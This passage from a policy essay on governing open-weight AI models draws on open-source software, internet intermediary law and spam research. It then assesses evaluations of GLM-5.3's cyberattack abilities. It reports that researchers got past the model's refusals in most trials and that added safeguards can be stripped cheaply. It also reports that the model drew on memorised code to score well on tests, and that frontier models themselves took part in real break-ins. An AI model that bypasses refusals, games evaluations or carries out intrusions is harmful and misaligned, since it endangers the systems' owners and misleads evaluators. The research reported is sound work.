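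Like Srikumar and colleagues, Cable and Black separate deliberate misuse from harm that the model's operator does not want. If a power company's model has a security flaw, for example, the developer can help by building in protections. Cable and Black concede that malicious users will bypass many protections, so they also recommend measures aimed at each harm. For sexual images made without consent, these include filtering training data and supporting victims.

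### Why weights are not source code

In *Open-Access AI*, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024) point to a more basic problem with the comparison to open-source software, arguing that a model's weights do not give outsiders what source code does. Programmers can change a program by editing its source code, but changing a model fundamentally requires the training data and details of the training process, which most developers keep private. They compare the weights to a finished cake, from which nobody can work out the exact ingredients and method.

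Faults are harder to trace in open models than in open-source software. Many people can test an open model and publish its failures, which is an advantage over a closed model whose owner decides who may look and what to disclose. Finding the cause of a failure is harder. Nobel and colleagues use the example of a model that overuses the word "delve". The habit might come from a particular variety of English in the training data, but without the data an outsider can only guess. Freund could trace a slow login to the files responsible, but someone who notices an odd answer from a model has billions of numbers to look through and can't simply read the cause from them.

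Outsiders can also make only limited repairs. Fine-tuning may discourage a bad behaviour, but it does not undo the original training. Nobel and colleagues note that a determined person can remove added safeguards for less than $200. Users who need a deeper correction have to ask the developer, as they would with a closed product.

Improvements to an open model do not flow back into a shared project as they do with open-source software. Intel and AMD both send changes to Linux so that it works well on their chips, and everyone who uses Linux benefits. A contributor to a model cannot reliably predict how changing the weights will affect the rest of its behaviour, and people who have adapted one version must redo the work when the developer releases the next. They also cannot easily take the project in a new direction. Apple built the core of its operating systems from existing open-source code,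 but nobody outside Meta could have turned Llama 2 into Llama 3 using the weights alone.

Nobel and colleagues may underrate what people can do with fine-tuning, which has produced useful models such as Vicuna and Meditron. Content filters and testing tools are also often ordinary software that people can improve together. But publishing the training data would close only part of the gap between open models and open-source software, because retraining a large model to correct a flaw could cost millions of dollars, while a volunteer can correct a few lines of Log4j at home.

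CISA now makes a similar distinction in its July 2026 guide, which says open-source software is no riskier than other software but tells federal agencies to treat "open source" AI differently, because the AI's licences do not require enough transparency to judge whether it is trustworthy. CyberScoop's *CISA issues recommendations to federal agencies on open-source software security* quotes Æva Black, who had left CISA by then, praising this part of the guide. If an agency cannot learn how a model was trained, CISA recommends handling it like proprietary software of uncertain origin, with stricter precautions. An agency can still take those precautions with an open model it runs itself.

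### Who installs the patch

Even a perfect repair would not replace the copies of a model that people have already downloaded. The same is true of software such as Log4j, but a company running an old copy is the likely victim of an attack, so it has a strong reason to update. Someone using an old model to commit fraud would only lose something useful by updating.

Open-source practice therefore carries over best to faults that users want fixed. The clinic whose fine-tuned assistant has lost its safeguards would benefit from a public notice of the problem, a numbered version and a tested replacement. It would also help if sites that distribute models adopted the security principles that package repositories now use, as Cable and Black recommend. These measures do little against the fraudster. Open-source practice helps there mainly by showing how to repair his targets, such as by patching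 the mail filter or the bank's systems, and this works only when the repair can be made in time.

The encryption controls are weaker evidence against restricting AI models than Mozilla suggests. Strong encryption was easy to reproduce, and a student could write Snuffle in a few pages. Only a few companies can train a leading AI model, so a restriction they agreed on might last longer. Encryption also mainly protects the people who use it. The government objected that it would lose access to information, but it could recover some of that access in other ways. A capable model can protect people too, but it can also carry out much of an attack.

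Bernstein's case gives little support to anyone claiming a constitutional right to publish weights. The court withdrew its opinion, and even that opinion covered only source code, which the judges described as text for people to read. They took no position on object code, the translated form that a computer runs, and weights are closer to object code than to source code.

An encryption rule meant for foreign adversaries weakened security for ordinary customers and still left websites vulnerable fifteen years after it ended. Restrictions on AI could likewise leave defenders with weaker tools than their attackers, as Hugging Face's staff found when commercial models refused to analyse the break-in. Anyone proposing to restrict a model should therefore say how defenders will get access to it and when the restriction will end.

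## What the governance of the open internet shows

The open internet is the other common comparison for open models. Nobody has to approve a new website or app before people can use it, and criminals use the same network as everyone else. For about thirty years, lawmakers and companies have argued over which of the firms that carry, store or publish material should deal with abuse. Dividing safeguards among the actors in the AI stack raises much the same question.

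### Where to put a safeguard

Network engineers faced a version of this problem first. In *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984) asked which part of a system should handle jobs such as checking for errors and encrypting data. Their main example is copying a file from one computer to another. The file may be damaged on the first disk, in the copying software, on the network or on the second disk. Making the network extremely reliable would remove only one of these risks. The receiving program would still have to read back its saved copy, calculate a checksum (a short number derived from the contents) and send it to the first computer for comparison with the original. Once the programs do this check, a near-perfect network mainly makes the transfer faster.

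Saltzer and colleagues' end-to-end argument is that a job belongs at the ends of a connection when only the programs there have the information needed to do it completely. They described a network at MIT that checked data each time it travelled between gateways, the machines linking local networks. Programmers therefore assumed their files were safe, but nothing protected the data while it sat inside a gateway. One faulty gateway swapped two bytes about once in every million bytes, and over time it corrupted parts of an operating system's source code. The owners had to compare their files with old printouts by hand. An application builder who assumes that the API provider is filtering requests could make a similar mistake.

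Narayanan and Kapoor's point about phishing has the same form as the end-to-end argument. A model that writes an email has no access to the page behind the link, just as a network cannot check whether a file was saved correctly. But the people at both ends of a file transfer want the file to arrive intact, whereas a fraudster controls one end and wants the safeguard to fail. Saltzer and colleagues considered a similar case. They thought encryption generally belonged at the ends, but that a network might also encrypt everything automatically in case a misbehaving user tried to send information out unencrypted. Applied to abuse, their argument supports safeguards at the victim's end, such as a mail filter, and gives little reason to trust safeguards at the abuser's end.

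The argument later took on a political meaning. The internet engineers' Network Working Group observed that a rule about where not to put functions had grown into a concern for keeping the internet open. *The Layers Principle* (Solum and Chung, 2004) gave lawmakers a related rule, that "the law should respect the integrity of layered Internet architecture". The bottom layer is cables and radio links, followed by the protocols that move data, then applications, and content at the top. In practice, the rule means dealing with a problem at the layer where it arises. If an article is libellous, a court should act against its author or publisher, not order a network company to block the address of the computer that stores it.

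Many websites can share one such address, so blocking it can also block sites that were not the target. In 2004 a federal court struck down a Pennsylvania law that made internet providers block sites with sexual images of children. The providers had cut off more than a million unrelated sites while trying to block fewer than 400.

Princeton CITP's *Layers* agreed that layering is central to the internet's design but doubted the connection Solum and Chung drew between layering and the end-to-end argument. Solum and Chung's principle is also harder to apply to AI, because while a libel clearly arises in the content, a fake sexual image may depend on the training data, a fine-tuned copy of the model and a convenient app, all from different people.

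### Carriers, hosts and publishers

A newspaper is responsible for the articles it prints, but a telephone company is not responsible for what callers say. American and European law both extend this distinction to the internet, but they differ in how they treat companies that store other people's material.

In the United States the main rule is Section 230, which Congress passed in 1996 and which appears in the U.S. Code as *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*. Courts may not treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If a forum user falsely accuses a dentist of fraud, the dentist can sue the user but generally not the forum, even if the forum knew about the accusation. A second provision protects services from liability for removing objectionable material in good faith. Section 230's protection does not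 cover federal crimes, intellectual property or, since 2018, certain claims about sex trafficking. It also does not cover material that the service helped to create, which could matter to a company whose AI model wrote the accusation.

A 1998 law created a separate system for copyright, called notice and takedown. A host avoids paying damages for its users' infringements if, among other conditions, it promptly removes material after a valid complaint. The user can object, and the host then normally restores the material unless the copyright owner sues.

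The European Union applies a form of notice and takedown to all kinds of illegal content. Its *Digital Services Act* (2022) kept key ideas from a 2000 directive, as Keller and Barata explain in *Digital Services Act (DSA)*. A carrier is not liable for traffic that it only passes on. A host is protected until it learns of illegal material, and keeps that protection only if it then acts quickly. A European dentist could therefore notify the forum, which would risk liability if it left a plainly unlawful accusation online. A recital of the act, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter II*, justifies the separate rules for carriers and hosts by their "different position and abilities". An article quoted in Eduverse's *Liability exemptions and no general monitoring* also rules out any general duty to monitor what users send or store.

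The largest services have further duties. Peers' *Digital Services Act* (2026) explains that the European Commission can designate platforms and search engines that 10% of the EU's population visit each month, and enforces the rules against them itself. It added ChatGPT to the list, as a search engine, in August 2026. *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that the Commission has also fined the marketplace Temu €200 million over illegal goods. In November, *Brussels accepts Meta commitments to simplify reporting of illegal content* (EUbusiness, 2026) reports, the Commission accepted Meta's promise of easily accessible tools for reporting illegal content. The promise came more than two years after the act's rules took full effect, and a right to notify a host does little for users who can't find the form.

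Both systems roughly match a company's duties to what it can know and control, which is also the idea behind layered safeguards for AI. Neither identifies the layer where action would do the most good. Finding that layer requires studying how a particular kind of abuse works.

### Following spam to the bank

*Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, 2011) did this for spam, tracing everything a spammer needed to turn a message into money at a time when most defenders were concentrating on filtering email. From August to October 2010, Levchenko and colleagues collected nearly a billion web links from spam, used automated browsers to visit the linked sites, and picked out shops selling medicines, fake luxury goods and pirated software. These shops belonged to 45 sales programmes, most of which ran the shops and took the payments while independent spammers brought in customers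 for a commission.

The researchers then attempted 120 purchases, of which 56 went through and 49 were delivered. One started with an email advertising Viagra, sent by a network of hijacked computers. The link led to a website with a Russian domain name, hosted on a machine in Brazil. The payment page was on a computer in Turkey, and the shop's bank was in Azerbaijan. Ten days later the tablets came in the post from Chennai, India.

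Defenders could try to break this chain at several points:

| What the shop needs | How concentrated the supply was | What a replacement takes |
|---|---|---|
| Domain name | One Russian registrar had almost 40% of the advertised domains | Often less than $1, and switching is easy |
| Web hosting | One Romanian company ran just over 10% of the web servers | A new host on demand, from about $30 a month |
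| Bank account for card payments | Three banks served the shops behind over 95% of the spam | Days or weeks, with set-up fees and money held back |

The 95% figure measures advertising, because Levchenko and colleagues weighted each shop by the amount of spam that promoted it. They did not know how much each shop sold. They also assumed that every site in a programme used the same bank, and their purchases supported this assumption, with two exceptions.

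Concentration alone does not create a choke point. Suspending the domains at one registrar would have disrupted a large share of the spam, but only until the spammers bought new names. By contrast, a shop that lost its bank had to find another willing to take a risky customer, and could lose the money the old bank was holding against refunds. Levchenko and colleagues proposed that American banks refuse certain card payments to the banks that served these shops. They expected that a blacklist based on test purchases could be updated faster than the shops could open new accounts.

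Card companies and brand owners soon began putting pressure on the shops' banks. In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) followed 40 programmes that sold medicines or software. The two-year study used 429 successful orders and records of about 170 complaints. Visa tightened its rules in June 2011. From November, brand owners made test purchases and complained to the card networks, which identified the shop's bank and could fine it. The shop's account nearly always disappeared within 30 days.

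McCoy and colleagues looked at what happened after 48 accounts that had drawn complaints went out of use. In 69% of cases, the programme's next successful order went through a different bank. In 21%, there were no more successful orders, which is close to the 18% for accounts that closed without a complaint. Software sellers fared worse, with no further successful orders in 6 of 16 cases after complaints, compared with 8 of 44 without.

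Those numbers are small, but the sellers' own messages support the same conclusion. One user of a Russian-language forum reported that all the counterfeit-software programmes had closed, and a pharmacy marketer complained that "Visa is burning us with napalm". McCoy and colleagues thought the software campaign worked because the company behind it pursued every programme and each new account. The complaints against pharmacies were less thorough.

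The surviving sellers adapted. Some asked customers for identity documents to keep out investigators, which also drove away real customers. Others stopped selling the complaining company's products. Pharmacies disguised their payments as groceries or cosmetics, and the share of mislabeled transactions rose from about a tenth in 2010 to nearly 70% in the study's last two months. One software seller took payments through a car-rental agency in Spain.

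Payment was a useful choke point because the shops depended on Western customers' cards and could not easily replace a bank. The brand owners also had the money and legal standing to keep complaining. Commercial AI hosts and apps need card payments too, so similar pressure can reach them. But a teenager who makes a fake sexual image of a classmate isn't selling anything, and the classmate lacks the brand owners' resources for test purchases and repeated complaints.

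### Detecting abuse in encrypted messages

With end-to-end encryption, only the participants' devices hold the keys, so the company carrying the messages cannot read them. This is probably the closest internet parallel to publishing a model, since the company has deliberately given up the ability to check content.

The company can still act on reports, because when someone reports a chat on WhatsApp, their app sends the company some recent messages in readable form. The company can also use metadata, which is information other than the contents of messages, such as when an account opened, how many people it writes to and how quickly. A new account that contacts thousands of strangers in an hour is probably sending spam, whatever its messages contain. In 2019 WhatsApp said it was banning over two million accounts a month for bulk or automated messaging, more than three quarters of them without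 a recent report from a user. That suggests a company can identify many spammers from metadata, although the number of bans does not show how many abusers WhatsApp missed or how many innocent people it blocked.

These methods have gaps. In a group that trades sexual images of children, every member may want the material, so nobody reports it. A fraudster who writes carefully to one victim leaves no unusual pattern. An API provider running an open model could look for unusual patterns across its customers' requests, even if it kept no copy of the text.

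### When intermediaries remove too much or too little

A company that leaves unlawful material online may be sued, but it usually risks little by removing lawful material by mistake, so it has an incentive to remove too much. After Congress added the sex-trafficking exception to Section 230, the security company Cloudflare stopped serving Switter, a social network used by sex workers. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, describes this as one of the law's harmful consequences and notes that it drew far less attention than Cloudflare's decisions about extremist sites.

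Cloudflare runs a content delivery network, which speeds up websites and protects them from floods of fake traffic meant to knock them offline. It doesn't publish the sites or store the original copies. *Navigating the Tech Stack* (Donovan, 2019) places such networks fourth among seven levels where someone can act against online content, after individual websites, large platforms and cloud companies, and before domain registrars, internet providers and governments. Companies further from the content usually know less about it and may take down more lawful material.

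In August 2019, a gunman who had allegedly posted a manifesto on the forum 8chan killed 22 people in El Paso, Texas. 8chan was linked to two other mass shootings that year. Its owner opposed moderation on principle, so activists pressured the companies that kept the site online. Cloudflare dropped it two days after the shooting, although its chief executive, Matthew Prince, said the company lacked the political legitimacy to judge content. Donovan, writing after the shooting, thought refusing service was the only option at that moment, but she did not want companies to keep improvising in a crisis. She proposed that they follow the strictest national law on hate speech, such as Germany's, until there was a global system. This would give companies a public rule, but it would also apply one country's limits on speech to everyone. Four years later, GNET (2023), a research network on extremism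 and technology, still found no consistent approach among content delivery networks.

The campaign against Kiwi Farms, a forum whose members organised harassment of individuals, shows how much such companies can achieve together. *No Easy Way Out* (Vu, Hutchings and Anderson, 2023) describes it as probably the most extensive industry effort of its kind. In August 2022 a member made a false report of murder that sent armed police to the home of a Canadian activist, who then started a campaign to have companies drop the forum. Cloudflare dropped it within two weeks, and a Russian competitor followed two days later. Several of the roughly fifteen companies that run the internet's main long-distance networks then blocked its traffic at times. The forum went down completely for about a week in September and again in October.

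Kiwi Farms then came back, as its operator found other routes and the campaigners lost interest. Vu and colleagues found that posts, active users and traffic had all fallen by about half. About 87% of casual users left, but half of the core members stayed. Halving a harassment forum's activity is a benefit, though the remaining members were the most committed. Deleting a model's listing on Hugging Face probably also deters casual users more than determined ones. Kiwi Farms also replaced Cloudflare's protection with a modified version of free, open-source software, as EFF reports, so campaigners had one less company to pressure.

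Sometimes an intermediary sees the harmful material and still fails to stop it. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* concerns scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Meta stores and displays these adverts and takes payment for them, so it has far more information about them than a content delivery network would. The finding is preliminary, but if it holds, Meta could have intervened and did not do enough. A platform that earns money from adverts has a reason to police them less strictly.

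### A model with no intermediary

Even Kiwi Farms depended on other companies, because a website stays reachable only if someone connects it to the rest of the internet and carries its traffic. A spam shop also needs a bank, and an encrypted message passes through the messaging company's servers. At each step, an outsider can complain to the company involved, or a court can order it to act.

A downloaded model needs none of this, because it runs just as well on a computer disconnected from the internet. As with the fraudster's bank letters, no intermediary can act until someone sends or posts the output.

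Some model outputs can be used without being sent to anyone else. For example, a person who asks a model how to grow a dangerous virus reads the answer on their own screen. The next company with a chance to notice may be a laboratory supplier, and only if the person has to order something unusual.

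## Naming the harm and measuring what open release adds

Nobody supervises a downloaded model. How much this matters depends on the harm and on what the model adds to what people could already do. If the fraudster could have written his bank letter just as well himself, the model has added little. Marginal risk is the harm an open release adds beyond what closed models and older technology, such as web search, already make possible. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposed a six-part method for assessing marginal risk, based on threat modelling, the computer security practice of working out who might attack a system, and how, before deciding what to protect.

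### The six parts of the method

Suppose the worry is that criminals will use an open model to break into a hospital's computers and demand a ransom. An assessment would need to cover:

1. The threat. The assessor names the attackers, their skills and resources, and the steps they would take. A lone hacker and a government agency work so differently that "malicious actors" is too vague to test.
2. The existing risk. Incident records and the prices of criminal tools help to show how often such attacks happen without open models. An assessor who skips this baseline may blame the model for attacks that would have happened anyway.
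3. The existing defences. These include technical measures, such as software updates and backups, and laws. The useful evidence is how well they work in ordinary hospitals, which may be much worse than in well-run ones.
4. Evidence of added risk. The best evidence compares similar attackers with and without the open model, or with a closed model instead. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that the closed model is safe, since people get round its safeguards too.
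5. The ease of defending against the new risk. Defenders will respond, perhaps with the same model. The assessor needs to know what they would have to change and how long it would take.
6. Uncertainty and assumptions. An assessment might assume that running a model stays expensive, for example. If it doesn't state that assumption, readers cannot tell when it has gone out of date.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the method to seven published studies of misuse and found six incomplete. Four offered no evidence of added risk. One of these found that open language models could give accurate information about viruses capable of causing a pandemic, but the same information was already on the internet. The six also included the cyberattack analysis by Seger and colleagues. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that none of the six was enough by itself to show that open models increased the risk, not that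 the studies were wrong.

They also criticised researchers for grouping different threats under one heading. Finding a flaw in a program and writing malware are both "cyber risks", but they take different skills and call for different defences.

The method has limits, some of which Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge. It does not weigh the risks of a release against the benefits, and it can't identify harms nobody has thought of. It also covers only deliberate misuse, so it excludes the clinic that accidentally weakens its assistant's safeguards.

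### The starting point for cyberattacks

In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues applied the method to automated searches for software flaws and judged the added risk low. Attackers already had fuzzers, which feed software odd inputs until something breaks, and Metasploit. The researchers knew of no evidence that criminals had successfully used open models for such searches. Defenders could use the models too, and had better access to their own systems. The conclusion depended on defenders keeping better access to the best tools and investing in using them, and on better models not dramatically changing the balance between attack and defence.

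By 2026 the third assumption was in doubt. An attacker who has found a flaw still needs an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to steal data or take control of a computer. When Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, to exploit flaws in the Firefox browser, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April, succeeded 181 times in a repeat of the experiment.

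Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) noted in June that researchers could already find many of the same flaws without models like Mythos. The main open question was what would happen once anyone could download a model that also wrote exploits.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company had trained the model to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. Z.ai delayed releasing the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. The journalists Baptista and Chen report that the safeguards included screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work and training it to refuse malicious tasks. Only the trained refusals come with the weights.

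Joshua Saxe, formerly the technical lead for AI security at Meta, notes in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that attackers already use AI to help write their tools. He thinks a privately run open model would also let them find unknown flaws and build exploits without anyone watching.

That would probably be most useful to a criminal group that can run an operation but has no exploit specialists. A major intelligence agency already employs such specialists, and a beginner may not know what to do with an exploit. GLM-5.3 also needs data-centre hardware, though a group with some money can rent it.

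### Anthropic's tests

Anthropic published its tests of GLM-5.3 on 29 September. Vonk (2026), a blogger who usually argues for running models on one's own computer, reports in *Open weights, no brakes* that the researchers kept everything in isolated environments and used targets that existed only for the tests.

The main test was ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn a known flaw into a complete exploit. The flaws were in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. GLM-5.3 built a working exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. In a second test, with 100 tasks based on open-source projects, the models had to take full control of a program. GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4% of the tasks and Mythos Preview on 6%. Opus 4.6 and the previous open model, GLM-5.2, both scored zero.

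Both differences between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview are small enough to be due to chance. For marginal risk, comparing GLM-5.3 with GLM-5.2 matters more, because anyone could already download GLM-5.2.

A 12% success rate per attempt understates the risk, because an attacker can keep trying. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, at least one of ten would work about 73% of the time. The real figure for a given flaw could be much higher or lower, since some flaws are easier to exploit than others.

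Anthropic's researchers also worked with the models directly. One of them set GLM-5.3 to work on a popular browser for a day, and spent less than an hour supervising it. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's maintainer. In another session, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash turned a known Chrome flaw into a working attack. This took eight hours of computing and 20 minutes of human attention, and would have cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. These sessions show how little of an expert's time an attack might need, but not what someone without that expertise could do.

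GLM-5.3 refuses when someone directly asks it to attack a critical system. Fasano and colleagues tried three simple ways around this refusal in a simulated environment, testing each variant 50 times, and the model complied in 64% to 100% of trials. None of the attempts worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. They concluded that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards significantly increased the abilities available to malicious users, but added that defenders could benefit from the same abilities.

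Two of the three techniques require access that Anthropic does not give its customers, so their failure on Claude shows the advantage of keeping weights private but is little evidence of which company better trained its model to refuse. The third technique could be tried on both models. It worked on GLM-5.3 in 64% of trials, while Claude refused, which suggests that Z.ai's training was weaker. Whatever the quality of that training, modified versions of GLM-5.3 were online within days of its release.

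### What other evaluators found

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published its own assessment on 17 September. CAISI called GLM-5.3 "the most cyber-capable open-weight model released to date", but judged it to be about four months behind the best American models. According to Vonk, CAISI scored GLM-5.3 at 61.1% on ExploitBench, compared with 100% for the best American result. On another test, ExploitGym, the scores were 9.4% and 44.4% respectively.

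These results look very different from Anthropic's, partly because the two evaluators counted differently. CAISI took the best of three attempts at each task and gave credit for partial progress, whereas Anthropic counted only complete exploits, as a share of all attempts. Anthropic also compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, a model from April, while CAISI used the best American results available to it. Both sets of results are consistent with a model that appeared in August, roughly equalled one from April and trailed the leaders by about four months.

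Both evaluators tested the American models with their safeguards off. That is a fair way to compare ability, but most customers cannot get those versions. If a criminal uses a closed model instead of an open one, the model may refuse the request and the company that runs it may notice the attempt.

In October the AI security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on longer attacks. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes 13 scenarios based on real incidents, in which the model had to plan an attack, carry out steps that depended on one another, and recover from failures. GLM-5.3 completed three of them at least once, using a foothold in one application to reach internal services, work across several machines and extract the target data. *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports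 that this was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, though GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models. Irregular used the version Z.ai had officially released, and the model refused none of the tasks.

Irregular also found a problem with tests that ask models to find planted flaws. When its researchers planted flaws in open-source code for GLM-5.3 to find, the model drew on its memory of the code in about 80% of the successful runs they examined. Remembering the original code can help a model spot a planted change, but not a real flaw that was there all along. High scores on such tests may therefore exaggerate how well a model finds previously unknown flaws.

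Evaluators can't solve this by cutting off the internet. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3* (2026), says the company let the model reach only a few essential sites during ExploitBench to prevent cheating. Irregular pointed out that such limits do not remove what a model already knows. Irregular's finding undermines the attack scenarios less, because they required the model to get into simulated networks and bring back data.

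Another evaluation, published by Japan's AI Safety Institute on 30 October, found that GLM-5.3's ability to develop attack code was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The evaluators disagree about how close GLM-5.3 came to the best closed models, but none of these results casts doubt on the jump from earlier open models.

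### How far open models trail closed ones

The gap between open and closed models gives defenders with early access, such as those in Project Glasswing, time to repair flaws before anyone can download a similar model.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated the gap in July. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports two kinds of test. The first had 70 short tasks, ranging from problems for someone with a general technical background to ones for specialists with more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as the best closed models of February.

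The second test used simulated company networks. In one of them, a model had to complete a 32-step attack across about 20 machines, which AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in November 2025. AISI treated this test as weaker evidence because it had fewer networks than short tasks. The networks also lacked active defenders and penalties for setting off alarms, so a model that did well in them might fail against a well-protected company.

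| Evaluator and date | Open model | Type of test | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Simulated networks | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, September 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Combined measure | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Index of cyber tests | 6 to 7 months |

The last row comes from Barry. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also supports AISI's shorter figure, rating that model's cyber abilities as similar to those of Opus 4.6 from February. AISI had measured gaps of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap seems to have narrowed. But the choice of test shifts the estimate by about three months, which is comparable to much of that narrowing.

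AISI warned that its July figures could not be used to predict whether open models would repeat the jump in ability that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made in April. Anthropic's results suggest that GLM-5.3 repeated at least part of it within about four months. So in this case, limiting access to Mythos Preview gave defenders roughly four months before people outside the programme could download a similar model.

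Two models with matching scores are not necessarily equally useful to an attacker. 4o4-ai's *Claude Mythos and misguided open weight fearmongering* summarises an argument by Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter *Interconnects*, that the weights are not enough without the computers and software to use them well. He also objected to treating the gap as fixed. But cost may not be much of an obstacle. AISI calculated that a long attack run cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open model. Those prices are for the developers' own services, where someone could still watch for misuse.

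### Whether defenders can respond in time

A smaller gap is less worrying if defenders can repair systems quickly. Browsers are a good example, because their makers update them often and automatically. But the developers of an open-source browser may publish the code for a repair before users receive the update, which gives attackers the same opportunity as any other published patch.

In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) tested GLM-5.3 on Firefox. The model turned published repairs into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A victim would only have had to click once. Human specialists could already do this, so the model probably adds speed, a lower price and availability to people who can't hire a specialist. Browser makers could respond by shortening the delay between publishing a repair and delivering it, but a hospital running old equipment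 may have no update to install.

In *Cyber Apocalypse Now*, a ChinaTalk interview, Saxe discusses why AI has so far favoured defenders, partly by finding and removing flaws in bulk. He also discusses how governments might train open models further to make powerful cyber weapons. These views are consistent if defenders have had the advantage so far because they had better models and used them first.

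Limiting access could still delay this threat by a few useful months, even if those who consider it unrealistic are right about the long run. In June, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI was making attacks faster and more sophisticated. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, interpreted their warning as an admission that they could no longer keep these abilities from malicious users.

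### Lambert's reply and the missing attacks

On 6 October, Lambert published *The cyber risk discourse is broken* in response to the warnings. Z.ai had released the GLM-5.3 weights more than a month earlier, and nobody had publicly traced a serious attack to the model. According to *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026), Lambert thought this weakened the case for banning open models.

The observation does count against the most alarming predictions. If the model had immediately set off a wave of attacks that shut down hospitals and banks, people would have noticed even without knowing which tool the attackers had used. Experts have predicted a "cyber Pearl Harbor" since the early 2000s, as ChinaTalk notes, and it has not happened. Closed models had also caused some of the year's most prominent incidents. *Lessons from the hacks* (Lambert, 2026), published in August, discusses a run of cyberattacks by leading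 models still in development.

But an attack is publicly attributed to GLM-5.3 only if the victim discovers it, an investigator identifies the model, and someone publishes the finding. Identifying the model is especially hard when it is open. OpenAI was able to say that its own models had broken into Hugging Face, but if the attack had come from a copy of GLM-5.3 on a privately owned machine, no AI company would have had records of it. Public reports therefore probably overstate the share of attacks that involve closed models.

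The absence of reported attacks is stronger evidence that none happened if an attack would probably have come to light. If p is the probability of a serious attack before any news, and q is the chance that such an attack would be publicly traced to the model, then the probability that an attack happened despite no report is p(1 − q) / [p(1 − q) + (1 − p)]. With p at 50%, hearing nothing lowers the estimate to about 47% if people would trace one attack in ten, and to about 17% if they would trace eight in ten. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows the real value of q for GLM-5.3. It was probably low in the first weeks, when criminals were still learning to use the model and victims of quiet thefts might not have discovered them.

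Researchers could learn more from measures that do not require tracing attacks to a particular model. They could compare how quickly attackers exploited newly patched flaws before and after August, or track the price of exploits on criminal markets. A sudden change would be better evidence than a count of the attacks that someone managed to trace to GLM-5.3, though it would not prove that the model was responsible, since closed models were improving too.

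For now, the evidence that GLM-5.3 added to attackers' abilities is much stronger than the evidence that it added to the harm. Lambert is right that laboratory tests cannot establish added harm, but his observation was a poor basis for dismissing the risk, particularly since it covered such a short period.

### Intimate images and biological weapons

Sexual images made without consent present almost the opposite problem. Kapoor and colleagues found clear evidence as early as 2024 that open models added to this harm, even though the models were far less capable. People had long made such images with Photoshop, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced more than 100,000 using older techniques. Open image generators let people fine-tune a model on a particular person and share it with others, who could then use it without technical skill. Several incidents had already followed.

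Some of these models run on a phone or a laptop, so Kapoor and colleagues did not think anyone could stop them from spreading. They thought it more practical to act against specially tailored models and against the distribution of the images. They also warned that better safeguards on future models would leave the existing ones in use.

A new image generator may add little to what people can do with older open ones, even though open generators as a group have added a great deal. If assessors compare each release only with the one before, they could approve a long series of small increases in risk without ever considering the total. They should therefore also state, as a baseline, what the risk would be if no open model of that kind existed.

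There have been very few biological attacks from which to estimate a baseline. Two 2024 studies, which Kapoor and colleagues cite, found that language models did not significantly improve access to the necessary information compared with the internet, but those studies tested much weaker models than today's. In February 2026, Transformer, a publication about AI policy, observed that the barriers to a biological attack are hard to identify, and that it is even harder to know whether AI is lowering them.

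The small trial in which novices used either Kimi K3 or Beam to plan the reconstruction of a virus is closer to the comparison the method requires, but it tested only planning on paper, not the laboratory work, where many attempts might fail. The absence of reports is even less informative here than for hacking, because serious biological attacks are so rare that years without one would be normal even if a model had doubled the risk. The first report could come only after people had started to fall ill.

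## What developers can do before releasing a model

The developer of an open model has to build in protection before releasing the weights. Users can leave out a content filter that runs beside the model, but the weights they download still reflect what the model did and didn't learn in training.

### Filtering the training data

A language model can answer questions about viruses because its training text discussed them. If the developer removes that text before training, the model has nothing to learn the subject from. The hard part is finding the dangerous documents among hundreds of millions of others without also removing ordinary biology.

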